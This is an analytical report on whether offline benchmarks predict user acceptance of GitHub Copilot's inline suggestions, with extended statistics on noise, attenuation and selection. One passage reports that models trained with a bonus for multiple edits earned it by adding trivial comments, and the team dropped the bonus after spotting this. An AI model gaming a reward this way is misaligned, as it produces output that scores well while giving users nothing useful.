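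In Phase 2, the team taught the 2-in-1 model to write completions too, so that a single "3-in-1" model could replace all the others. They did this with further reinforcement learning alone, raising the share of completions among the suggestions in the training data from one third to about two thirds. Fourteen candidates reached A/B tests in Phase 1 and ten in Phase 2. The team stopped four of the Phase 1 tests early, which leaves ten complete tests per phase. The control group used the three old models in Phase 1, and the 2-in-1 model and the completion model in Phase 2.

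The team mainly wanted to replace the old models without making suggestions worse, so a candidate could succeed without beating the control. If many candidates are about as good as the product they replace, the differences are small and harder for a benchmark to predict.

### From checkpoint to A/B test

Five offline benchmarks helped to decide which versions reached users:

| Benchmark | Test material | Score |
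|---|---|---|
| Augmented HumanEval | Code with one line, several lines or a random span removed | Pass rate on unit tests |
| Simulation Tests | Set editing scenarios | Total for suggestion quality, out of 77 (79 in a later version), and a separate percentage for avoiding bad suggestions |
| Output View Kind | Recorded editing situations | How often the model makes each kind of suggestion, or none |
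| Pseudo-Online Evaluation | Recorded situations with a known user reaction | A language model's verdict on each new suggestion |
| Qualitative Must-Haves | 19 cases based on faults found in internal testing | Cases passed, according to a language model |

Only Augmented HumanEval gives a pass rate. Output View Kind describes a model's typical behavior, such as how often it leaves the code unchanged, and does not measure quality.

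Late in Phase 1, the team settled on a selection process that starts by running the Must-Have cases at every hundredth training step. If step 400 does well, for example, the team may also try every tenth step from 350 to 450. The extra effort is worthwhile because nearby checkpoints passed different numbers of cases in the two training runs that produced the released models, where scores ranged from 14 to 19.

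Promising checkpoints go on to the other four benchmarks. Members of the team then use the best ones in their own work, and a larger group of human testers evaluates them. Their feedback determines which candidates enter an A/B test. To pass, a candidate must achieve the intended improvement without a statistically significant decline in any of several guardrail metrics, such as accepted suggestions and ARC. The team still holds back a passing candidate if the results are too uncertain or if testers find an unacceptable fault. If no candidate passes a stage, the engineers change the data, the training or the client.

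Ordinary users therefore never see the checkpoints with the worst benchmark scores. This protects them, but it also removes the cases where a benchmark would most easily have predicted failure.

### Pseudo-Online Evaluation

The team designed one benchmark specifically to predict users' reactions better than the others. Pseudo-Online Evaluation works as follows:

1. The team collects recorded editing situations in three groups of equal size. In one group the user had accepted an earlier model's suggestion, in another the user had rejected it, and in the last the model had suggested nothing.
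2. The candidate receives the same code and editing history, and proposes one or more edits or none.
3. A judge, which is a language model, evaluates each proposed edit. It also sees the earlier suggestion and what the user did with it.
4. The team turns the judge's verdicts into an acceptance rate, a rejection rate and a no-edit rate, and divides acceptances by rejections.
5. It also checks whether the candidate withholds the right suggestions. It calculates how often the candidate proposes nothing where the user had rejected the earlier suggestion, and divides this by how often it proposes nothing where the user had accepted.

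Suppose the benchmark has 300 situations, 100 in each group, and a candidate proposes at most one edit in each situation. The judge accepts 105 of its edits and rejects 70, so its acceptance-to-rejection ratio is 1.5. The candidate proposes nothing in 46 of the situations where users had rejected a suggestion and in 20 of those where they had accepted one, so its ratio for withholding is 46/20, or 2.3. Real candidates had similar ratios. Among nine versions of the 2-in-1 model, the median acceptance-to-rejection ratio was 1.49, and the released version scored 2.23 for withholding.

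This benchmark avoids some of the problems of artificial tasks because its situations come from real editing and include moments when users didn't want a suggestion. But users reacted to the old suggestion, not the new one. If a user accepted `total / count` and the candidate proposes `total / len(items)`, the judge can reasonably infer that the user would have liked the new version. A rejection is harder to interpret because the user may have disliked that particular code or may not have wanted any help.

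The benchmark results may also depend on how Gong and colleagues developed the judge, as they acknowledge. They adjusted the grader used in training over 24 rounds to bring its verdicts closer to users' recorded reactions, and they used the same situations for the benchmark. A candidate trained to score well with that grader may therefore do well on the benchmark without doing equally well with new users.

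The benchmark did help the team spot a bad training method. At one stage, the engineers gave the model a bonus reward for proposing several edits at once, and some versions earned it by adding trivial comments. The median acceptance rate on Pseudo-Online Evaluation was 30.7% for nine versions trained with the bonus and 34.4% for nine trained without it. The team dropped the bonus, although the versions also differed in other ways.

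### The correlations

For each candidate, Gong and colleagues compared benchmark scores with the percentage change in users' behaviour relative to the control group. They calculated the correlations separately for each phase because the controls differed. Some candidates lacked scores on some benchmarks, so each figure in the table is based on eight to ten A/B tests. All the online measures are per-user averages.

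| Offline measure | Online measure | Rho in Phase 1 | Rho in Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented HumanEval, several lines removed | ARC after 30 seconds | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Augmented HumanEval, several lines removed | ARC after 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Simulation Tests, total | Suggestions shown | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Simulation Tests, total | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests, total | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
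| Simulation Tests, total | Suggestions ignored | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Pseudo-Online acceptance-to-rejection ratio | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Pseudo-Online acceptance-to-rejection ratio | ARC after 30 seconds | 0.06 | −0.55 |
| Pseudo-Online acceptance-to-rejection ratio | ARC after 5 minutes | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Pseudo-Online rejection rate | Suggestions dismissed | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Output View Kind, responses with no edit | ARC after 30 seconds | 0.24 | −0.31 |
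| Output View Kind, responses with no edit | ARC after 5 minutes | 0.28 | −0.19 |

The table omits the Must-Have cases because only one Phase 1 candidate had a score on them. In Phase 2, their correlations with ARC, suggestions shown and suggestions accepted were all between 0.06 and 0.13.

The pass rate on Augmented HumanEval had a weak positive correlation with ARC. There was little reason to expect a stronger one in Phase 1, because the benchmark measures how well a model completes code, and a separate model still handled completion for both groups of users. The candidates took over completion only in Phase 2, where the correlations were somewhat higher. That increase is consistent with this explanation, but with so few candidates, it could easily be due to chance.

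The study doesn't correlate the pass rate with the number of suggestions accepted, and none of its comparisons uses the acceptance rate. ARC is the nearest available measure, but it also depends on how long the suggestions are. The results are evidence against the idea that a higher pass rate reliably leads users to keep more code, but weaker evidence on whether it makes them more likely to accept a given suggestion.

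In both phases, candidates that did better with the judge in Pseudo-Online Evaluation tended to have fewer suggestions dismissed, as expected. The Phase 1 correlation of −0.71 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes early candidates whose high dismissals helped prompt the team to build the benchmark. Phase 2 is a fairer test, with a correlation of −0.45, but the data are compatible with anything from −0.92 to 0.34.

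Candidates with a better acceptance-to-rejection ratio tended to have lower ARC in Phase 2. One possible reason is that a model can avoid rejections by making short, safe suggestions. A team that selected candidates by this ratio might therefore lose useful code.

Gong and colleagues treat these correlations as hypotheses to test, each about one outcome. They believe Pseudo-Online Evaluation captures part of what makes a suggestion unwelcome, and they want to develop each benchmark around the outcome it is supposed to predict. They do not say that raising a benchmark score would change users' behaviour, or that the scores would correctly rank future candidates.

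Microsoft's and ByteDance's results can both be true, because none of Microsoft's five benchmarks works like RepoMasterEval, and ByteDance measured the acceptance rate instead of ARC. But a general upward trend may explain part of ByteDance's result. Such a trend is less likely to create a correlation in Microsoft's data, because Microsoft often used Copilot's candidates to test separate changes instead of building one candidate on another.

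### More suggestions or better ones

The highest correlation in Microsoft's data, 0.84, is between total Simulation Test score and the number of suggestions that users dismissed. A team that chose Phase 1 candidates by this score would have tended to pick the ones with the most dismissed suggestions.

The score also rose with the number of suggestions shown and, in Phase 2, had almost no relation to the number accepted. Gong and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with a benchmark that reflects how often a model makes suggestions. They add that the pattern doesn't show how well the benchmark separates wanted suggestions from unwanted ones.

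A model that makes more suggestions can score higher on a benchmark if most of the scenarios call for an edit, because it has more chances to be right. Suppose a developer would welcome a suggestion at 50 moments in a day and would not welcome one at 150 others, but the benchmark includes only the 50. The table compares two invented models.

| | Cautious model | Eager model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions at the 50 welcome moments | 30 | 45 |
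| Of these, correct and accepted | 24 | 27 |
| Suggestions at the other 150 moments | 15 | 60 |
| Benchmark score | 48% | 54% |
| Suggestions shown in the day | 45 | 105 |
| Suggestions not accepted | 21 | 78 |
| Acceptance rate | 53% | 26% |

The eager model scores six points higher and makes three more useful edits, but the developer gets almost four times as many unwanted suggestions. Across a series of such models, the benchmark score would rise strongly with the number of suggestions shown and dismissed, but only slightly with the number accepted.

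Simulation Tests includes a separate score for avoiding bad suggestions, which should penalise a model that makes suggestions too readily. Gong and colleagues don't report how that score correlates with users' behaviour. The two released models also scored almost the same on it. On the first version of the benchmark, the 2-in-1 model scored 91.2% and the 3-in-1 model scored 92.0%. On the second version, both scored 89.1%.

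A large number of dismissals doesn't necessarily mean that a model's suggestions are bad, either. With the final model and its adapted client, users dismissed 5.29% of the suggestions that did not appear as grey text, down from 6.89% with the old system. But the new system showed more of these suggestions, so the average user dismissed more of them in total.

*Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) reports that some Copilot users asked for fewer suggestions while others wanted Copilot to do more. The team therefore trained the model to follow a low, medium or high eagerness setting, which covers both how often the model makes a suggestion and how large each edit is.

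A single benchmark score is harder to interpret when the same model can behave in three ways. A benchmark that marks "no edit" as wrong may favour the high setting, even for developers who would choose the low one. Different measures of acceptance may also favour different settings. In Steenhoek and Abdullaev's demonstration, the low setting builds a Python class through five small suggestions and the high setting through three larger ones, so a developer who accepts everything produces more acceptances on the low setting.

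### Faults that the benchmarks and the A/B tests missed

When benchmark and A/B test results are both misleading but agree, a team has no discrepancy to alert it to the problem. This happened in the second of Phase 1's four rounds of A/B tests. Two candidates met the team's criteria in both the benchmarks then in use and the A/B tests, but further testing inside the company found that they made suggestions too often, inserted code in the wrong place and duplicated existing code.

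The misplaced insertions show how a serious fault can go undetected by both kinds of measurement. For example, a developer adds a `password` field after the `email` field in one part of a program, and the model correctly works out that other parts need the same field. It then suggests the right text in the wrong place, either before `email` or one field too late. A model from the first stage of reinforcement learning had this fault, although its A/B test showed no significant decline in any of the protective measures. Staff found the fault by continuing to use the model.

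A developer who accepts a misplaced line and then moves it still adds to the count of acceptances. An A/B test can also miss faults that affect only a small share of suggestions, because the results are noisy. In the test of the released 2-in-1 model, for example, dismissals were 16% higher than in the control group, but the uncertainty was too large for the difference to be statistically significant. Gong and colleagues stress that a non-significant result does not show that two models are equally good.

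In response, the team collected 355 corrected examples of misplaced insertions, gave them extra weight in training and added a second grader to check only for this fault. It also turned the problem cases into the Must-Haves benchmark and made Pseudo-Online Evaluation its main offline measure. It used the other three benchmarks to guard against declines.

The Must-Haves scores barely correlate with any online measure, but they can still be useful. The team wrote the cases to catch known faults that the online measures had missed, so there was little reason to expect a correlation. The scores are also a poor measure of a model's overall quality. The two released models passed 19 and 18 cases, but that is partly because the team had used the same cases to choose them.

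### A higher pass rate and fewer retained characters

At the start of Phase 2, the team removed the separate completion model and let the 2-in-1 model handle completions without further training. Compared with the old pair of models, users accepted 22.45% fewer suggestions and ARC after 30 seconds fell by 18.99%. The 2-in-1 model had seemed able to handle completions because it had passed 92.0% of the single-line problems on Augmented HumanEval.

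Part of the reason may be that every Augmented HumanEval task requires the model to fill a gap, so the score doesn't measure how often the model would offer a completion. In the editor, the model first has to choose whether to complete the code at the cursor, edit something else or do nothing. On the recorded situations in Output View Kind, the 2-in-1 model proposed nothing 55% of the time, and fewer than half of its suggestions were grey-text completions.

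Training on completions raised the pass rate further. Yet in the A/B test of the final model without the client changes, ARC fell:

| | Offline benchmark | A/B test, model only |
|---|---|---|
| New system | 3-in-1 model | 3-in-1 model |
| Compared with | 2-in-1 model alone | 2-in-1 model and completion model together |
| Result | Pass rate up from 92.0% to 93.7% (one line removed), 75.9% to 82.3% (several lines) and 84.2% to 88.0% (random span) | ARC down 13.27% after 30 seconds and 11.56% after 5 minutes |

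The improvement on the benchmark and the decline for users don't necessarily conflict, because the two comparisons have different baselines. On Augmented HumanEval, the 3-in-1 model completes code better than the 2-in-1 model does by itself. In the product, however, most completions had come from a specialist model, and Gong and colleagues don't give its benchmark score. If the specialist would have scored higher than the 3-in-1 model, the pass rate and ARC would agree. The specialist was a strong model, since GitHub had announced 20% more accepted and retained characters when it introduced its custom completion model.

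A rough calculation can put both models on the same baseline. The 2-in-1 model alone and the 3-in-1 model each went through an A/B test against the same pair of older models. If the pair's results count as 100, they compare as follows:

| | Old pair of models | 2-in-1 model alone | 3-in-1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 100 | 77.6 | 102.9 |
| ARC after 30 seconds | 100 | 81.0 | 86.7 |

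On these figures, the 3-in-1 model had about 33% more acceptances than the 2-in-1 model alone and about 7% higher ARC. Both changes are in the direction the benchmark predicted. This comparison is only weak evidence for the benchmark, because the tests took place at different times with different users and the difference in ARC is well within the margin of error. But it does mean the 13.27% fall is not good evidence against the benchmark. The lesson for the company is to score the whole system it plans to replace, because the improvement over the 2-in-1 model did not show how the new model would do against two models working together.

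Users accepted about as many suggestions from the new model as from the old pair, but kept fewer characters. Dividing one result by the other gives roughly 16% fewer retained characters per accepted suggestion. The team had expected this problem because it had seen some completions stop too early, for example after the first line of a function. It had added longer examples to the training data and a grader that failed incomplete code. The average insertion on the offline benchmark grew from 38 to 59 characters, but writing longer suggestions in offline tests didn't reliably lead users to keep more code. Five of the nine earlier Phase 2 candidates had significantly lower ARC after five minutes than the old system.

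With the four client changes, the loss of ARC was no longer statistically significant, and Microsoft released the model. Microsoft's public account of users' reactions claims more than the data support. The second part of VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) reports significant "measurable improvements in user satisfaction". Gong and colleagues describe a survey sent to about 200 of the most active users in an internal trial of the new model. Of the 25 who replied, three thought suggestions had improved and 22 noticed no difference. All of them knew they were in an experiment, and they were comparing that week's suggestions with their memory of earlier ones.

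## How much noise there is in the scores, the acceptance figures and their correlation

ByteDance reported a correlation of 0.96 between benchmark scores and acceptance. Copilot's team found correlations of only 0.07 and 0.30 between pass rate and characters retained after 30 seconds. Chance alone could produce a gap that wide between two equally good benchmarks, because ByteDance had only four versions and Copilot's team had at most ten in each phase. The pass rates and acceptance figures behind each correlation also contain errors.

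### The error in a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's problems as a random sample from all the problems its builders could have chosen. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that deviation. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent problems, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A pass rate of 80% on HumanEval's 164 problems has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/164), or 3.1 percentage points. A pass rate of 40% on RepoMasterEval's 115 Python problems has a standard error of 4.6 points. The 95% confidence intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors to either side, are 74% to 86% for the first and 31% to 49% for the second.

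The formula assumes that the problems are independent, but problems from the same source tend to be easy or hard together. On one reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Wu and colleagues took their Python problems from three repositories and their TypeScript problems from three others.

Suppose results on two problems from the same repository have a correlation of 0.05. The usual correction multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (average group size − 1) × 0.05. With about 38 problems per repository, this multiplier is 2.9, and the standard error grows from 4.6 to 7.7 points. The 0.05 is an assumption, and three repositories are too few to estimate the real value.

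### Comparing two versions on the same problems

Companies mostly care about the difference between two versions. If each version was tested on a different set of 164 problems and scored about 80%, the standard error of the difference would be 3.1 × √2, or 4.4 points. The new version would need a lead of almost nine points for statistical significance.

Versions normally take the same problems, however, so a hard set lowers both scores. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the problems on which the versions disagree. Take an old and a new version with these results:

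| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 120 problems | 10 problems |
| Old version fails | 14 problems | 20 problems |

The old version solves 130 of the 164 problems (79.3%) and the new one solves 134 (81.7%), a gain of 2.4 points. To estimate the paired standard error, take the square root of the number of problems that only one version solves, then divide by the total number of problems. This gives roughly √24/164, or 3.0 points. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −3.4 to 8.3 points, which is narrower than it would be without pairing but still includes a decline.

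*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of the difference between two scores is usually close to the standard error of a single score. For ByteDance's Python problems, that would be about 4.6 points if the pass rate was near 40%, so the 6.3-point gain of version 1.2 would have an interval from −2.7 to 15.3. The 8.1-point gain in TypeScript, measured on 173 problems, would have an interval from about 1 to 15 if the pass rate was near 30%. These intervals are rough because the pass rates are assumed and because successive versions of one model may differ in their results on fewer problems than Wang's pairs did.

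### Repeated answers and nearby checkpoints

Wang separates two causes of error. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same problem differently each time. Data noise arises from the choice of problems, and it remains even if the model always gives the same answers. A team can reduce prediction noise by generating several solutions per problem and averaging the results. For HumanEval and a pass rate of 50%, Wang gives the smallest difference between two models that would be statistically significant:

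| Comparison | One answer per problem | Average of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

The first few extra answers per problem reduce the variance of a score the most. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of solving a problem is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per problem instead of one cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. Extra answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third is data noise.

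Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, makes repeated runs agree more closely, but it is not a substitute for averaging them. On a benchmark of code reasoning, Wang found about the same total noise at a low and a high temperature, but more of it at the low temperature was data noise, which averaging can't remove.

Coding agents' scores also vary from run to run, since one early choice can change everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measures this variation on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run pass rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across that study's 60,000 attempts, and notes that many published improvements are only 2 to 3 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same study's estimate that detecting a two-point gain takes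 about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs because averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of runs.

Even 36 runs measure only how well the agent does on those 500 problems. Users bring different problems, so a benchmark score meant to predict acceptance is also subject to data noise, the variation that comes from which problems are in the benchmark.

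Scores also jump between checkpoints saved a short time apart in training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that one small model's accuracy on a set of science questions varied by up to 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. They divide the spread of scores among different models by this variation between checkpoints to get a signal-to-noise ratio. Across benchmarks, the ratio correlated at 0.79 with how reliably small models' results predicted the ranking of larger ones. The spread alone and the variation alone were both poor predictors of that reliability.

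Their study didn't involve users, but the ratio shows why it is difficult to choose between final candidates. If four versions score between 30% and 45%, and nearby checkpoints typically differ from their average by 1.5 points, the ratio is 15/1.5 = 10. If four final candidates score between 43% and 46% with the same noise, the ratio is only 3/1.5 = 2.

Copilot's 19 Must-Have cases are an extreme example. A checkpoint with a 90% chance of passing each case would pass 17.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Chance could explain much of the observed range of 14 to 19. Some of the variation was probably real, since each of the two training runs had a stretch of consecutive checkpoints that each passed at least 18.

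### The error in an A/B test

The table shows the A/B test of Copilot's released 2-in-1 model, as reported in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*:

| Measure per user | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +2.25% | −6.3% to +10.8% |
| Suggestions accepted | −2.63% | −12.0% to +6.7% |
| Suggestions dismissed | +16.00% | −3.1% to +35.1% |
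| ARC after 30 seconds | +2.94% | −6.1% to +12.0% |
| Time to display | −6.77% | −8.8% to −4.8% |

Copilot's test measured speed precisely but not acceptance. The estimated change in accepted suggestions is −2.63% ± 9.35%, with a standard error of 4.8%. At Facebook, training on logged completions raised accepted suggestions by 6.2%. A test as imprecise as Copilot's would detect a gain of that size only about a quarter of the time. Narrowing the margin from 9.35% to 2% would take about 22 times as many users.

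Comparing two candidates from separate tests is harder still because both estimates contain error. If each has a margin of 9.35%, the difference between them has a margin of about 13%.

The margins are wide mainly because some developers use assistants much more than others. In the 2022 data from Ziegler and colleagues, users accepted a mean of 504 suggestions in four weeks, but the median was 293 and the most active user accepted 5,851, about as many as 20 median users combined. In a group of 1,000, replacing an average user with this one would raise the group's mean by about 1%.

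The number of suggestions accepted varied widely between users, with a standard deviation of 639, or 127% of the mean. By a rough estimate, a test with that much variation needs about 1,400 users in each group for a margin of error of 9.35%, and about 63,000 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2% gain.

Copilot's team limits heavy users' influence on ARC by counting at most 35,000 characters per person. The cap reduces noise, but it also hides any effect on what people accept beyond it.

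An acceptance rate varies less than a count, but it can look far more precise than it is. Among Ziegler and colleagues' users, the share of shown suggestions that stayed mostly unchanged after 30 seconds averaged 22%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Because one developer's decisions resemble each other, the standard error should be calculated with each user as one observation, which gives 0.35 points for 1,000 users. Treating the roughly 1.9 million suggestions those users see as independent would give 0.03 points, less than a tenth as much. Two groups of 1,000 users would have to differ by about one point for the difference to be statistically significant.

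### Weekends, novelty and before-and-after comparisons

ByteDance compared different months, so the number of weekend days, which varies from eight to ten in a 30-day period, can affect its results. Acceptance among Copilot's American users was about 1.5 points higher at weekends than on weekdays. With that difference, two extra weekend days would raise a monthly rate by 0.1 points, assuming equal use every day. Python acceptance fell by the same amount from ByteDance's version 1.0 to 1.1. Weekends can't explain the larger changes, such as the 3.9-point rise in TypeScript acceptance.

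Random assignment doesn't remove novelty effects, because only one group gets the new system. Developers may try a new kind of suggestion out of curiosity, or reject it until they learn what it is good for. Suppose a change raises acceptance by 6% in the first week and by 2% after that. A one-week test would measure 6% and a two-week test about 4%, both higher than the lasting effect of 2%. Plotting the effect day by day would show the decline, although each day's estimate would be noisier than the estimate for the whole test.

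### Correlations from a handful of versions

If a benchmark has no relation to acceptance, the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders of four versions by acceptance are all equally likely. One of them matches the benchmark's order perfectly and another reverses it, so a perfect ranking has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. Four versions therefore cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With five versions, a perfect ranking has a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017, which is below the threshold.

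The same count weakens the evidence against HumanEval at ByteDance. Eight of the 24 possible orders give a correlation at least as strong as −0.80 in either direction, so chance would produce a correlation that strong a third of the time. Pooling the Python and TypeScript results doesn't increase the number of versions.

For longer series, statisticians usually transform the correlation *r* into a quantity whose error is easier to calculate, a method due to Ronald Fisher:

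$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad SE(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m-3}}$$

where *m* is the number of versions. For r = 0.3 and ten versions, z is 0.31 and its standard error is 1/√7 = 0.38. The interval for z runs from −0.43 to 1.05, which converts back to correlations from −0.41 to 0.78. The method is only approximate for rank correlations and small samples, but the true interval would be similarly wide.

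The same formula gives the power of a study:

| True correlation | Chance of detecting it with 10 versions | Versions needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 29 |
| 0.7 | 63% | 13 or 14 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 7 |

At ByteDance's pace of about a month per version, 29 versions would take almost two and a half years. The client and the users' work would change a great deal in that time.

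### How measurement error weakens a correlation

These calculations take every score at face value. Random error in either measure pulls the observed correlation towards zero, an effect known as attenuation. Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank correlation, published the formula in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{benchmark}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{acceptance}}}$$

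Reliability is the share of the variance between versions that reflects real differences. Suppose the versions' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. Each HumanEval score has a standard error of about 2.2 points after the shared difficulty of the problems cancels out, so the benchmark's reliability is 3²/(3² + 2.2²) = 0.65. Suppose also that the versions' true effects on accepted suggestions have a standard deviation of 4%, and that each A/B test has Copilot's standard error of 4.8%. The A/B test's reliability is then 4²/(4² + 4.8²) = 0.41.

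On average, measurement error reduces the observed correlation to 0.52 times the true one (the square root of 0.65 × 0.41). A benchmark whose true correlation with acceptance was 0.8 would therefore show a correlation of only 0.41 on average, and one with a perfect correlation would show 0.52. Detecting a true correlation of 0.8 would take about 44 versions with these errors, compared with about ten if the measurements were error-free.

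Error in the A/B tests only makes it harder for a company to tell how good the benchmark is, while error in the benchmark makes it a worse guide, because the company has to decide using the noisy score. In this example, a single score from an otherwise perfect benchmark would have a correlation of 0.81 (the square root of 0.65) with the candidates' real effects. Averaging several runs of the benchmark would improve the decision.

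Attenuation might explain Copilot's weak correlations, but it can't show that the true correlations are strong. The formula describes the average effect of measurement error, and in a sample of ten, the errors can also raise the correlation by chance. Attenuation also makes ByteDance's 0.96 harder to take literally, because either the company measured both quantities much more precisely than the Copilot tests did, or chance raised the correlation.

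### Testing only the promising candidates

Because Copilot's team sends only checkpoints with good benchmark scores to A/B tests, the candidates' scores cover a narrower range, which lowers the correlation. If selection shrinks the standard deviation of scores to a fraction *u* of its original size, the correlation becomes

$$r_{\text{selected}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

Suppose the correlation between scores and acceptance would be 0.7 if every checkpoint went to users. If only the top tenth by score go to users, and scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the scores falls to about 41% of the original. The correlation then falls to 0.37, even though the benchmark is the same.

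Copilot's team also narrowed the range of outcomes by excluding from its correlations the four candidates whose tests it stopped early. Including those candidates would have strengthened the correlations if their benchmark scores were poor, and weakened the correlations if their scores were good.

Selection on several criteria can even reverse a correlation. Suppose a candidate reaches users if it has either a high score or enthusiastic testers. The candidates that reach users with mediocre scores are the ones testers liked most, and they may do better with users than the high scorers. Copilot's selection process used several benchmarks and human testers, so its negative correlations don't necessarily mean that a higher score is harmful.

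Which correlation matters depends on the decision. A team choosing among three finalists needs the lower correlation because it is comparing only good candidates. The higher one matters to a team checking whether the benchmark is a useful first filter. That team could estimate it by giving a few low-scoring but safe checkpoints to small groups of volunteers.

### Many tests and lucky winners

With a threshold of 0.05, a test of two identical systems finds a significant difference 5% of the time. Copilot's team reports 12 measures per A/B test. If the measures were independent, an unchanged system would have a 46% chance of at least one significant result. Testing 24 unchanged candidates would involve 288 comparisons and produce about 14 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.0042 for 12 measures.

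The correlations have the same problem. The team presents 32, and one or two would be significant by chance even if no benchmark predicted anything. To correct for this, it used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict than Bonferroni when several results are strong. But a single strong correlation among the 32 would need a p-value below 0.05/32, or 0.0016. With ten versions, that takes a rank correlation close to 0.9, and the highest was 0.84.

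The Pseudo-Online ratio and dismissals had a correlation of −0.71 in Phase 1. The team drew 5,000 random samples from its own A/B tests, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the correlation each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from −0.95 to −0.09. Because that range excludes zero, someone who had tested only this pair might have reported a discovery, but the correlation was not significant after correction for all the pairs tested.

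Choosing the candidate with the best result also exaggerates its gain. Suppose ten candidates are all as good as the current system, and each A/B test has a standard error of 4.8%. The best of the ten will appear to raise accepted suggestions by about 7% on average. Requiring statistical significance doesn't solve this. A candidate with a true gain of 5% is significant only if its measured gain is above 9.35%, so any significant gain would overstate the true one by more than 87%. Copilot's team acknowledges that its published effects may be inflated because they come from the same tests it used to choose the models.

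This happens with benchmark scores too. If ten checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 80% and each score has a random error of two points, the best will score about 83%. A company that releases that checkpoint will see a three-point gain on the benchmark and no gain among users, even if the benchmark measures exactly what users want. Rerunning the winning checkpoint would remove the part of the gain due to prediction noise, and testing it on new problems would also remove the part due to data noise.

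### What a weak or a strong correlation can establish

Combining Copilot's two phases gives a somewhat clearer estimate of the correlation between pass rate and ARC after 30 seconds than either phase alone. Averaging the transformed correlations, and treating each phase as ten independent tests, gives 0.19, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.61. This is good evidence that the team could not have used the pass rate to rank its finalists accurately by their A/B results. The pass rate may still be related to what users keep, because noisy tests and the removal of weak candidates would both have lowered the correlation.

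The same calculation for the Pseudo-Online ratio and dismissals gives −0.60, with an interval from −0.84 to −0.16. This is the most promising result in the Copilot data, but it is one pair chosen from many.

ByteDance's correlation of 0.96 is based on four versions, and Fisher's formula gives it an interval from about −0.01 to 0.999. The formula is crude for so few versions, but its result is consistent with the count of 24 orders, and it leaves open almost everything from no relation to a perfect one. The agreement between Python and TypeScript is some further evidence of a relation, which the interval doesn't take into account.

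More versions would reduce the role of chance, but they would not remove the effects of selection or of a client that improves alongside the model. For a stronger test, the company could record before each A/B test which candidate scores higher on the benchmark and by how much. In a series of ten tests, a benchmark no better than a coin toss would have only about a 1% chance of picking the better candidate nine or more times. Each test would need enough users to show reliably which candidate was better.

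## How benchmarks and users rank rival models

Many assistants let developers choose among models from different companies, so an assistant's maker has to rank rival models as well as its own versions. Rival models often differ more in ability than successive versions do, but they also differ in speed and in how much code they write. Comparing acceptance rates across products would not work, because each product has its own users and client.

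### Copilot Arena

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free VS Code extension, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, that shows a developer completions from two models at once. The extension stacks them, and the developer presses Tab to accept the top one, presses Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing. Accepting a completion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it, and the developer learns which models were competing only after voting.

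Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The researchers turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength β. The chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

The method finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can use results against other models to compare two that were rarely paired.

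| Model | Strength | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Codestral | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.04 | −0.07 to −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.04 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.07 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.10 |
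| GPT-4o mini | −0.15 | −0.19 to −0.12 |

The gaps between models are small. DeepSeek Coder is 0.22 ahead of GPT-4o mini, so the formula gives it only a 55% chance of winning a vote between them. The intervals of the five models in the middle overlap so much that their order is uncertain.

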